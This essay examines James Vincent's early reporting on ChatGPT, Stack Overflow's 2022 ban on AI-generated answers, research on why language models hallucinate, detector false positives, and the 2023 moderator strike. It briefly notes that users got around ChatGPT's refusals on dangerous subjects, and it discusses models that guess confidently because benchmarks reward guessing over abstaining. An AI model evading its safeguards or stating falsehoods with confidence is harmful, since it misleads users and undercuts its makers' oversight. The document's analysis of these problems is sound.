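# James Vincent's early reporting on ChatGPT and the spread of AI-generated text

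## What Vincent wrote about ChatGPT in its first days

James Vincent is a journalist based in the UK. In late 2022 he was a senior reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site, where he had covered AI and robotics for eight years. He later became a senior editor there, according to Science Friday's *James Vincent*. He also wrote *Beyond Measure*, a book about the history of measurement.

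On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could try for free, and Vincent reported on it the next day. On 5 December he reported that the programming site Stack Overflow was banning ChatGPT's answers, and later that week he published an essay on AI's arrival in ordinary life. The three pieces describe a program that wrote well enough to be useful immediately but made errors so often that it caused trouble. They also include an explanation for those errors, which later research allows us to test.

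### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

ChatGPT began as a large language model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Before further training, such a model simply continues whatever text it receives. To make it hold a conversation, OpenAI (2022) hired human trainers to write sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and adjusted the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked different answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a "reward model" that scores an answer by how much trainers would probably like it. Finally, OpenAI tuned the chatbot towards high-scoring answers and repeated the process several times. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

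The tuning made a visible difference. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, both models were asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT, an older model, accepted the premise and described how excited Columbus was, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506.

But rankings reflect trainers' preferences, and trainers can prefer a wrong answer. OpenAI warned on launch day that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were incorrect or nonsensical, and gave three reasons this was hard to fix. The reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate answers written by trainers also misled it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned rather than what the trainer knows. OpenAI added that the chatbot was wordy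 because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

### The launch report

In *OpenAI's new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, Vincent called ChatGPT's results "often strikingly fluid" and the chatbot "definitely a huge improvement on earlier systems". His examples, mostly gathered from people posting their experiments online, ranged from explanations of scientific concepts to debugging in the voice of a pirate. He found the TV scripts uneven. ChatGPT answered trivia so well that he thought the examples too boring to print. It could also write basic academic essays, which he predicted would cause big problems for schools and universities.

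Vincent contrasted this with cases in which ChatGPT confidently stated falsehoods. Carl Bergstrom, a professor of computational biology, had asked it to write a Wikipedia entry about him. The entry had the right format but included several biographical details that were entirely false. Most other readers would have had to look up the details that Bergstrom could immediately recognize as false.

The code example is more instructive because Vincent could not settle it. One user had posted a ChatGPT answer containing code and said that Google was "done". Another said the code in that answer was garbage. Vincent wrote that he was no programmer and would not judge. This was honest, and it put him in the same position as anyone who reads a fluent answer outside their own field. Readers need time and expertise to check whether such an answer is correct, and here even a reporter with eight years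 on the AI beat did not have enough.

The same cases led Vincent to doubt that ChatGPT could replace search engines. Enthusiasts reasoned that a chatbot trained on the web could do so if it presented the web's information accurately and in a friendlier form. Vincent replied that the problem was meeting that condition. He also reported that users could get around the bot's refusals to discuss dangerous subjects, and linked this to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend.

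These early examples do not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong. The report collected striking successes and failures from the first day of use, and people post what is striking. A few days later, in *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022), Vincent wrote that nobody could say with certainty what percentage of such systems' output was false. The early cases do show that an answer could be both polished and false, with nothing in the prose to reveal the error.

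OpenAI said the purpose of a public demonstration was to find flaws. Vincent ended his launch report by asking when companies would start pushing these systems "into the wild" and what would happen when they did.

### The essay on AI going mainstream

In his essay the following week, Vincent described a friend who worked in higher education, had studied English and had never formally learned to code. The friend told him that he had used ChatGPT that morning to write an Excel macro, a small program that automates steps in a spreadsheet. The macro was half decent and saved the friend a few hours. Vincent wrote that his jaw dropped.

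The friend had asked questions, pasted the resulting macro into Excel and debugged it, and he found this easier than searching Google. This is the best case for the chatbot in any of the three pieces. A user who runs a macro often finds out within seconds if it fails, whereas an invented line in a biography such as Bergstrom's produces no error message. Vincent did not dwell on this difference.

To explain the surprise, Vincent borrowed the term "capability overhang" from Jack Clark, an AI policy specialist and former policy director at OpenAI. It means abilities that a model already has but that nobody has yet thought to test for. Clark argued that researchers' tools for exploring models were crude, so a model's makers could release it without knowing most of what it could do. Clark made the same point about GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison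 quoted on his blog in March 2023. He added that people who don't know everything a model can do also can't know all the ways it could be misused.

Vincent added that the bottleneck had been access. ChatGPT was built on existing technology: GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had sold software developers access to it through an interface. In late 2022, the model could hold a natural dialogue and anyone with a browser could try it. He saw the same pattern in image generation, where Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had given the public access to techniques that researchers had been developing for years. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but the effects of access and improvement are hard to separate because ChatGPT became easy to reach and better at conversation on the same day. The Columbus example suggests that the improvement in conversation mattered too.

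The essay expressed both excitement and worry. Vincent asked, without answering, how colleges would adapt to AI-written essays, what would become of the creative industries, and whether machine learning would create a tsunami of spam that would ruin the web forever.

Vincent had been asking versions of these questions for almost four years. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model, but withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious applications (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (2019), Vincent was struck more by the program's flexibility than by its fluency, since it could translate and summarise without specific training for either. He asked what else it had learned that nobody knew about, which is the idea of capability overhang, though he did not use the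 term. He also found the prospect of "unceasing but cogent nonsense" unsettling, and quoted the researcher Jeremy Howard's warning that such text could fill Twitter, email and the web and drown out all other speech. Later that year The Verge reported that a marketing agency, Fractl, had filled a demonstration blog with AI-generated text, including advice about Instagram filters that do not exist. A partner at the agency predicted a "massive tsunami" of such content. In July 2020 a Verge headline described GPT-3 as astonishingly powerful but still flawed. Vincent had therefore largely formed his view before ChatGPT appeared. That may have made him quick to notice errors that fitted it, but it also means that the warning about spam was made well before ChatGPT's release.

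### Why a fluent answer can be false

Vincent explained the errors twice. In the launch report he reported some researchers' view that chatbots are "stochastic parrots", whose knowledge comes only from statistical regularities in their training data and not from any human-like understanding of the world. In the Stack Overflow article he wrote in his own voice that language models use those regularities to predict the next words, so they "lack hard-coded rules" for how systems in the world operate and tend to produce "fluent bullshit". His explanation combines a claim about where errors come from (statistics) with a claim about what is missing (rules, or understanding), and the two claims have not held up equally well.

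The parrot phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). In lecture slides on the same theme, Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, defines a stochastic parrot as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Much of the argument concerns readers, who are used to text that someone meant. They make sense of synthetic text as well, and supply part of the coherence they find in it. This explains well why a false biography of Bergstrom persuades, but it helps much less in predicting which sentences will be false, since ChatGPT's successes and failures came out of the same process.

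A more exact account arrived three years after Vincent's reports. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide plausible texts into a valid set *V* and an erroneous set *E*, and consider a simpler task than writing: given a text, say whether it is valid. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, because it assigns each text a probability, and one can label the texts above a certain threshold valid and the rest erroneous. Suppose that half the test items are true training examples and half are errors drawn at random. The authors prove that

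$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{valid?}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false and err with the subscript "valid?" is its error rate on the simpler task. The fraction is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies at the threshold, and ordinary training on text pushes it towards zero. A model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones must therefore write false ones.

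For example, no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from its first training will give false dates for at least about a fifth of birthdays overall. It can learn Einstein's birthday because the date appears so often. Details of a professor's career are more obscure, which would explain why ChatGPT wrote an encyclopedia entry that got the facts wrong but the spelling and tone right, since those follow regular patterns that a model can learn.

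The proof is limited in how it accounts for false statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 work builds, has no notion of truth beyond whether a statement appears in the source. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it writes something Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is correct. The 2025 version connects errors to truth by assuming that everything in the training text is valid. Real training text contains false statements, which lead to another kind of error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test in which models repeat common human misconceptions that they have learned accurately from their training text.

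All of this supports the statistical half of Vincent's explanation, but the explanation needs one correction, because Kalai and colleagues insist their result does not depend on next-word prediction. Errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, however the model produces its words, and a human speaker also says one word at a time.

The half of the explanation about missing rules is weaker. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Its developers did not need to hard-code a rule for counting letters. Where a pattern exists, a better model can learn it, and programming is full of patterns. Hard-coded rules would not have made the biography accurate either. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system, made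 of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, that never states a falsehood, but only because it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

That raises the question of why chatbots abstain so seldom, and here Vincent's account left something out. He described the human ratings but did not connect them with the errors, although OpenAI's launch post did. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests by which developers compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave full marks for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an admission of ignorance. Under such scoring a one-in-365 guess at a birthday beats silence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives figures for two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

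| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer given | 1% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers alone puts the older o4-mini ahead, though it was wrong almost three times as often. The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and penalise mistakes to match. At a threshold of 90%, an error would lose nine points and a correct answer would earn one. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that spreads responsibility across the field's scoring habits is convenient for a developer. The arithmetic of guessing holds regardless, and the table shows that a model can be made to guess far less while losing few correct answers.

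The parrot image also suggested a limit on what models could do, and they have since passed it. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. Models have since proved major theorems. Every step of a proof must be correct, so sounding right is not enough. Whether the models understand mathematics as people do is a separate question, but readers can no longer infer much about what a language model cannot do from the phrase "only statistical regularities".

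Vincent's central observation, that fluency is no evidence of accuracy, still holds. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about federal court cases. The paper says models have improved greatly since then, but it also notes invented material in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language made for that purpose, but a paragraph about Carl Bergstrom's career has to be checked by a reader who knows the facts.

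## Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers in December 2022

Stack Overflow is a public site where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them for free. Anyone who later has the same problem can read the answers. The site depends on readers who know the facts. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Upvotes earn the author points, called reputation. Volunteer moderators can delete posts and suspend users.

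None of this guarantees that an answer is correct. In *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, Abdelaziz (2026) studied a sister site that follows the same model. He cautions that acceptance shows approval but doesn't prove an answer correct, and that reputation measures past activity on the site rather than expertise. A convincing wrong answer can therefore earn points until somebody notices the mistake.

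The points can also help a programmer in a close contest for a job, according to Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022). In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on a forum for users of the Python language, one participant worried that people and bots would build up reputation with AI answers and then use it to post spam. On the Ethereum site in 2022, the median wait for a first answer was more than three hours, while a chatbot needed only seconds, so someone who knew nothing about a topic could be the first to answer dozens of questions in a day.

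### The moderators' argument

ChatGPT came out on a Wednesday. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reported a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT had more than a million users by Sunday night. On Monday 5 December, a group of Stack Overflow moderators announced a temporary ban on ChatGPT text. Vincent covered the ban the same day in *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow*.

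Stack Overflow's moderators wrote in *Temporary policy* (2022) that ChatGPT was right too rarely, which made its answers "substantially harmful" to the site and to people looking for correct ones. Stack Overflow had always received bad answers, and its voters and moderators had ways of dealing with them, but ChatGPT's wrong answers typically looked as if they might be good, so a glance was not enough to sort them. They were also very easy to produce, and many of the people posting them had neither the expertise nor the willingness to check them first. VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted this last point, but Vincent left it out. The answers arrived in thousands, and often someone who knew the subject had to read one in detail to establish that it was bad. The moderators said this had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who look after quality.

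The argument for the ban depends on the answers being numerous, plausible and unchecked by the people posting them. Voters would quickly downvote thousands of obviously bad answers, and experts could review a few dozen plausible ones. If posters had checked their own answers, the people who stood to gain the points would have done the work.

The moderators did not have enough expert readers to remove bad answers one at a time, so they decided to deal "with users, rather than individual posts". They would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the announcement, even if the posts "would otherwise be acceptable". Exempting good answers would have defeated the purpose, because moderators would still have had to work out which answers were good. The ban covered everything on the site except the text on users' own profiles.

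Vincent found that users on Stack Overflow's discussion boards and on Hacker News, a technology forum, broadly supported the ban. Users warned, however, that moderators might have trouble recognising AI-generated answers. He also thought the episode mattered beyond Stack Overflow. He wrote that there had previously been little evidence of language models doing harm in the real world, but that in this case the scale of their output had created a new problem.

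Vincent was less clear about who had made the decision. He credited the announcement and its reasoning to the site's "mods", but later wrote that "the company has judged" the risk of misleading users to be too high. Among other outlets, VICE credited the moderators, while Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers* (2022) treated the post as a statement by Stack Overflow itself. The moderators' own account, in Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), confirms that the moderators who happened to be on the site that weekend imposed the ban after consulting the company. They made it temporary because they felt they had no right to impose a permanent rule in this way. The distinction between the moderators and the company mattered in 2023, when moderators went on strike over the company's instructions for enforcing the ban.

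The ban may have improved posts but reduced participation. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit, before and after the announcement. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer and received more upvotes than those on Reddit, but users posted fewer questions and answers, and first-time contributors also appeared to decline. Upvotes only measure approval, however, and the ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, which makes it hard to separate the rule's effects from the chatbot's. As a check, the researchers looked at Italy's temporary national ban on ChatGPT, which they say supports their findings.

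### What it costs to check

The moderators could not read everything. If, for example, users posted 1,000 AI-generated answers and a competent reader needed ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 167 hours.

| | 52% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check all 1,000 | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Wrong answers among them | 520 | 50 |
| Checking time per wrong answer found | 19 minutes | 200 minutes |

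If a check takes *c* minutes and a share *p* of the answers is wrong, finding one error takes *c*/*p* minutes on average. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues later measured the 52% error rate for ChatGPT in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), and the 5% represents a much better model.

If nobody checks the answers, the better model leaves 50 wrong ones on the site instead of 520. But checking them all takes just as long, because readers don't know which ones they can skip. Each error therefore takes about ten times as long to find, and a volunteer who has to read for more than three hours to catch one mistake may reasonably decide to stop checking.

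The error rate at which it makes sense to stop checking every answer depends on how many people will read the answers. In the sample that Kabir and colleagues used, the most popular questions averaged about 28,750 views and the least popular averaged 42. Spending two hundred minutes to remove a mistake is worthwhile if thousands of people might copy it into their programs, but probably not if hardly anybody will see it.

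Ten minutes per answer may also be too low. Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 person-hours labelling 517 answers, or 25 minutes each. At that pace, 1,000 answers would take about 418 hours, though an ordinary check should be faster because their total included agreeing on categories and labelling individual sentences for several kinds of fault. Writing a plausible answer by hand probably takes at least as long as checking one, which limited how much work authors could create for readers until ChatGPT could write the answers for them.

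### How often ChatGPT was wrong

Vincent had no measured error rate. He relied on the moderators' account and on users' anecdotes, including one from a Hacker News user who had found ChatGPT's coding answers wrong more often than right. The moderators wrote of a "high rate" of errors but published no count, and after a weekend of clearing up bad answers, they were likely to remember the bad ones. This was reasonable evidence for a news report five days after the launch, but it did not show whether ChatGPT was wrong a fifth of the time or four fifths. As Vincent had noted, nobody could know the error rate across everything ChatGPT wrote, but researchers can estimate one for a defined set of questions from a sample.

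Kabir and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 517 Stack Overflow questions, balanced by popularity, type and date. They put each question to the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared the reply with the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources. They found that 52% of the replies contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose.

Some of the 52% of answers counted as incorrect may still have been useful, because a single false statement was enough to put an answer in that group. The sample also came straight from ChatGPT, whereas people might have selected or edited the answers they posted. However, the error rate was 58% for questions asked after ChatGPT's release and 47% for older ones, and the newer questions are closer to what people were asking when the moderators imposed the ban. ChatGPT also did worse on unpopular questions (58% incorrect) than on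 popular ones (45%), which fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues that models make more errors about things that rarely appear in their training text.

The kinds of error help explain why the answers looked right. Conceptual errors, in which ChatGPT misunderstood the question, were the most common. Of the errors in code, 48% were wrong logic and 39% were misuse of a library or function, sometimes one that did not exist. Only 2% were mistakes in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, which usually show up as soon as someone tries to run the program. Code with wrong logic may still run and give the wrong result.

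The researchers also ran a user study with 12 participants, 11 of them students. Each had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a human. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven participants blamed their mistakes on explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read.

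Participants checked about five pairs each, or roughly two minutes per answer, so the 39% reflects quick reading more than careful checking. The study found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors. This is at most weak evidence against the moderators' claim that checking takes expertise, because 12 people are too few to rule out a link and two minutes may be too short for expertise to help much.

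Participants were better at recognising ChatGPT's style than its mistakes. They picked out its answer 81% of the time but identified incorrect answers only 61% of the time. This gives some support to banning answers by origin instead of by quality. But the participants saw two answers side by side and knew that one came from ChatGPT, while a moderator has to decide from a single post whether to punish its author. An error rate of one in five would be far too high for that.

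The moderators' case also depended on human answers being better than ChatGPT's. Kabir and colleagues could not measure how much better they were, because they used accepted human answers as the reference. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites a 2023 study of privacy-related questions on Stack Overflow that judged 74% of human answers and 71% of ChatGPT's to be accurate. If the gap was often that small, the trouble in December 2022 came more from the number of answers ChatGPT let people post than from ChatGPT being unusually inaccurate.

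### AI coding answers in 2025 and 2026

All of these measurements describe early models, and later ones are much better at answering programming questions. On the factual coding questions in *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 50.7 and GPT-5 averaged 67.2. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), four newer models correctly answered between 70% and 83% of questions about particular codebases. The tests differ too much to compare these figures directly with the 48% of GPT-3.5 answers that were error-free, but current models still get a substantial minority of hard questions wrong.

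The closest recent parallel to the work of Kabir and colleagues is *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about languages for designing computer chips. The researchers put 363 Stack Overflow questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1, and had 19 engineers compare the replies with the accepted answers. The engineers found 69% of the models' answers verbose, compared with 6% of the human ones. About half of the models' answers fully covered the accepted answer, 41% covered part of it and 8% missed it. The researchers warn against reading this as an error rate, since the accepted answer may not be the only good one. The engineers found the model's answer more readable on 58% of the questions, although they could see which answer was the model's. *RepoProbe* (2026), which tested how well 20 models explain codebases, similarly found that their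 explanations were often well organised but left out required points.

Many programmers now have AI agents write complete changes to a project, which is much harder than answering a forum question. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge each change into the main code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed automated tests, and found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would. A harder test, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), grades changes against criteria for what a maintainer would accept and gives no credit to a change that fails an essential requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6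 Astra 42.8% when the test came out in October.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of 6,774 changes that AI agents wrote and maintainers merged, has the most telling result on how much work checking takes. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for these changes as for human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest, so maintainers had little way of knowing which to check more closely. Somewhat reassuringly, the same agent supplied about 70% of the fixes. My example assumes that people do all the checking, and if AI can reliably do part of it, each check will take them less work.

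Developers' trust in AI fell while its accuracy was rising. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reported that the share who distrusted AI output's accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, even though 84% were using AI tools or planning to.

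Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that trust jumped to 87%, but the survey had changed the possible answers, and the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 12% did not trust it for most work, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Developers used AI in a similar way. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, where they can check the result fastest, and 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

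## What happened to the ban from 2023 to 2026

In December 2022, Vincent reported that users worried moderators might not be able to recognise AI-generated answers. Mistaking a person's own writing for AI text could drive that person away. Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer sites run by one company. Within six months, the company had decided that moderators were guessing wrong too often.

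### The instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023 the company told moderators, in a private forum, to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full instructions only in late July. Staff had run AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, on posts that predated ChatGPT. The detectors labelled 32% of these posts as AI-generated, give or take 6 points. The error rate fell to about 12%, give or take 7 points, when two detectors had to agree, and rose to about 50% when a hit from either one was enough.

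These figures are consistent, since two detectors that each flag 32% of posts and agree on 12% will together flag 32 + 32 − 12 = 52%. But the company then wrote that half of the flagged posts could be human. A test on human posts alone can't show that, because the human share of flagged posts also depends on how many AI posts there are.

The second finding was that some countries had disproportionately many suspensions for AI use. The company cited research in which detectors mislabelled 45% to 80% of writing by non-native English speakers. It had no record of users' native languages, so it compared countries. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many suspensions as its share of participation would predict, Bangladesh 2.7 times and India 1.75 times, while the United States had 0.6 times. One user objected that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. That is plausible, since a chatbot that writes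 fluent English is most useful to people who find English hard. The country figures cannot distinguish heavier use from biased detection.

From then on, the only evidence of AI use that moderators could act on was the author's voluntary admission. Obvious leftovers from pasting, such as ChatGPT's remark about the date its training data ended, counted as an admission. Moderators could not use detector scores or their intuition, which the company argued people had trained on the faulty detectors. They could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, but only on the grounds of quality, which meant returning to the work of judging answers that had overwhelmed them in December.

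### The strike

Moderators across the network went on strike on 5 June. Zoe, one of Stack Overflow's moderators, told DevClass that 15 of the site's 24 active moderators had joined. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the strikers' open letter by 9 June, including over 100 of the network's 538 moderators. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, their tool for catching spam.

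The moderators replied that the company had tested the wrong thing. Zoe said that most of their detection did not rely on AI-text detectors, because these were unreliable. Moderators looked at patterns in users' behaviour and combined them with other techniques. If so, the company had good evidence against the detectors, but the 32% error rate was much weaker evidence that the suspensions were wrong.

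The strikers had grievances besides AI. The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, based on more than 2,000 forum messages and 14 interviews, traces the strike to years of frustration with a company that made decisions without consulting its volunteers.

In an essay for The Verge that June, Vincent wrote that the company had "essentially reversed the ban". Mithical, a moderator who helped write the open letter, told IT Brew that the company had technically not reversed it, but had forbidden moderators from enforcing it in almost all cases. Mithical's account was more exact, since the rule itself remained, but Vincent was right about the practical effect. The company's instruction was short-lived.

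### Disputed estimates of AI answers

Stack Exchange published its statistical case two days into the strike. Its software saves a draft whenever a writer pauses for several seconds, so somebody who pastes in a finished answer should leave fewer drafts than somebody who types one. Many people who write their own answers also leave few drafts. The company therefore tracked the ratio between answers with many drafts and answers with few, and estimated the number of AI answers from changes in that ratio. This method gives a rough total for the site but cannot identify which answers are AI-generated.

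By this measure, Stack Overflow received about 700 AI answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers, but only 70 to 100 a week by June. Suspensions stayed high during this time. Among people who posted three or more answers in a week, moderators suspended 6.6% within the next three weeks, up from about 0.4% before the ban.

The company argued that these numbers could not both be right unless moderators were suspending many innocent people. About 110 users were being suspended each week, so if each had posted just three AI answers, the site should have been receiving at least 330 a week, but the draft count implied fewer than 100. The company also reported that the number of frequent answerers had fallen 42% since ChatGPT's release, and suspected that wrongful suspensions were partly to blame.

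The argument depends on the draft count, and moderators and users attacked it from several directions:

- People who use ChatGPT might change a word here and there to disguise the result, which would save extra drafts and make them look human.
- One commenter had found a single account that posted 14 obvious ChatGPT answers in an hour, about as many as the company estimated for the whole site in a day.
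- Moderators had offered to take a blind test on posts of known origin, and said that the company had declined.
- The company said it could not substantiate many of the suspensions that users had appealed, but Stack Overflow's moderators could find only three such appeals that staff had raised with them. In one the user admitted using ChatGPT, in another staff were satisfied that the user had, and in the third staff agreed that the user was unlikely to have written each answer for its question.

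The rise in suspensions is also ambiguous. Someone who opens an account, pastes in a dozen answers and loses the account the same day still counts as a frequent answerer for that week. The company told DevClass that suspensions had risen sharply among users with "little or no prior content contributions". It meant newcomers with original things to say, but throwaway accounts would fit the same description. The company's estimate for June was probably too low, since people had good reason to learn to hide their pasting. Even so, the number of wrongful suspensions is unknown, and a blind test would have been the obvious way to estimate it.

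### Why most flags would be wrong

The company had stronger evidence about detectors. It retested one, from the AI company Hugging Face, on 500 answers that predated ChatGPT, and at the ordinary setting the detector wrongly flagged 18% of them, give or take 3.4 points. If a moderator ran it on 1,000 answers and 25 were AI-generated, in line with the company's estimate of 2.5%, it would flag about 176 of the 975 human answers. Even if it also caught all 25 AI answers, only 25 of its 201 flags, or about one in eight, would be right.

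In general, if a share *r* of the answers is AI-generated, and the detector flags a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the human ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{c\,r}{c\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

A detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and raising the score needed to flag a text reduces false positives. The table applies the company's measured rates to the same 1,000 answers, on the generous assumption that the detector never misses an AI answer.

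| Score needed for a flag | False-positive rate | Human answers flagged | Flags that are right, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% | 176 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 1 in 13 | 75 | 25% |
| 0.97 | 1 in 20 | 49 | 34% |
| 0.9975 | 1 in 50 | 20 | 56% |

The last row roughly matches the standard at which the company said it would start considering a detector. At that standard, nearly half the flags would still be wrong, and in practice such a strict setting would also miss some AI answers.

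Moderators, however, did not pick answers at random. Suppose they checked only users who behaved suspiciously, such as by posting long answers on unrelated subjects within minutes, and half of those users' answers were AI-generated. The detector with the 18% false-positive rate would then wrongly flag 90 of every 1,000 answers and correctly flag up to 500, so about 85% of its flags could be right. It can therefore be a reasonable second check on users already under suspicion, even though it is useless for scanning a whole site.

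Testing several answers by the same person should help further. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging three human answers in a row would be 0.18³, or about 0.6%. But the company warned that they may not be, because a writer whose style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. Non-native speakers are particularly at risk of this.

### The settlement

Three representatives from each side negotiated through June and July and reached an agreement on 2 August 2023. Stack Exchange withdrew the May instruction and replaced it with an interim policy that let moderators act on one "strong" sign of AI use or several "weak" ones. Moderators did not have to report these signs every time they acted, but had to be able to produce them if staff asked. Philippe Beaudette, the executive who wrote the May instruction, also apologised to moderators who had felt it accused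 them of racism. The strike ended on 7 August, after the striking moderators voted 50 to 0 to stop.

The company kept the list of signs secret at the moderators' request, because anyone who knew it could use it to avoid detection. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how often the signs are wrong. One moderator wrote that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were "pretty much back" to how they had been. The reversal Vincent described had lasted about ten weeks.

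### Did banning AI answers help?

Even where the ban was enforced, its benefits are hard to measure because it came only five days after ChatGPT's release. Researchers have mostly tried to get around this by comparing changes on sites that banned AI answers with changes on similar sites that did not, and attributing the difference to the ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the ban.

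*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, compared Stack Overflow with a Reddit forum and found that after the ban, Stack Overflow's answers were longer and better rated, but users posted less. The number of answers fell more steeply among users with higher reputation, according to the paper's online appendix. However, ChatGPT may have affected the two forums differently. If it was a better substitute for Stack Overflow's narrow technical questions and answers than for Reddit's looser discussion, posting would have fallen more on Stack Overflow even without a ban.

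The researchers' check against Italy's national ban avoids the timing problem, because Italy blocked ChatGPT months after its launch. But Italians lost access to ChatGPT, whereas Stack Overflow's users could still consult it but could not post what it wrote. To connect the two cases, the researchers asked 440 people how they would answer questions on a forum that prohibited AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants expected their effort to rise by 0.62, their friendliness by 0.38 and the depth of knowledge in their answers by 0.11. This supports the finding about longer answers, although people's predictions about their own diligence may be unreliable. It doesn't help explain why posting fell.

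Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied the whole Stack Exchange network in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. Eighteen of its communities had banned AI answers by April 2023, on different dates. The researchers matched 15 of them with 85 similar communities that had no ban and compared their weekly activity. Questions rose by about 13% after a ban. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of roughly 16%.

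Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, where the number of questions rose by about a quarter and the share that quickly received an accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. A second statistical method, better suited to bans that start on different dates, showed no significant effect for all communities combined but again showed both effects in the non-technical ones.

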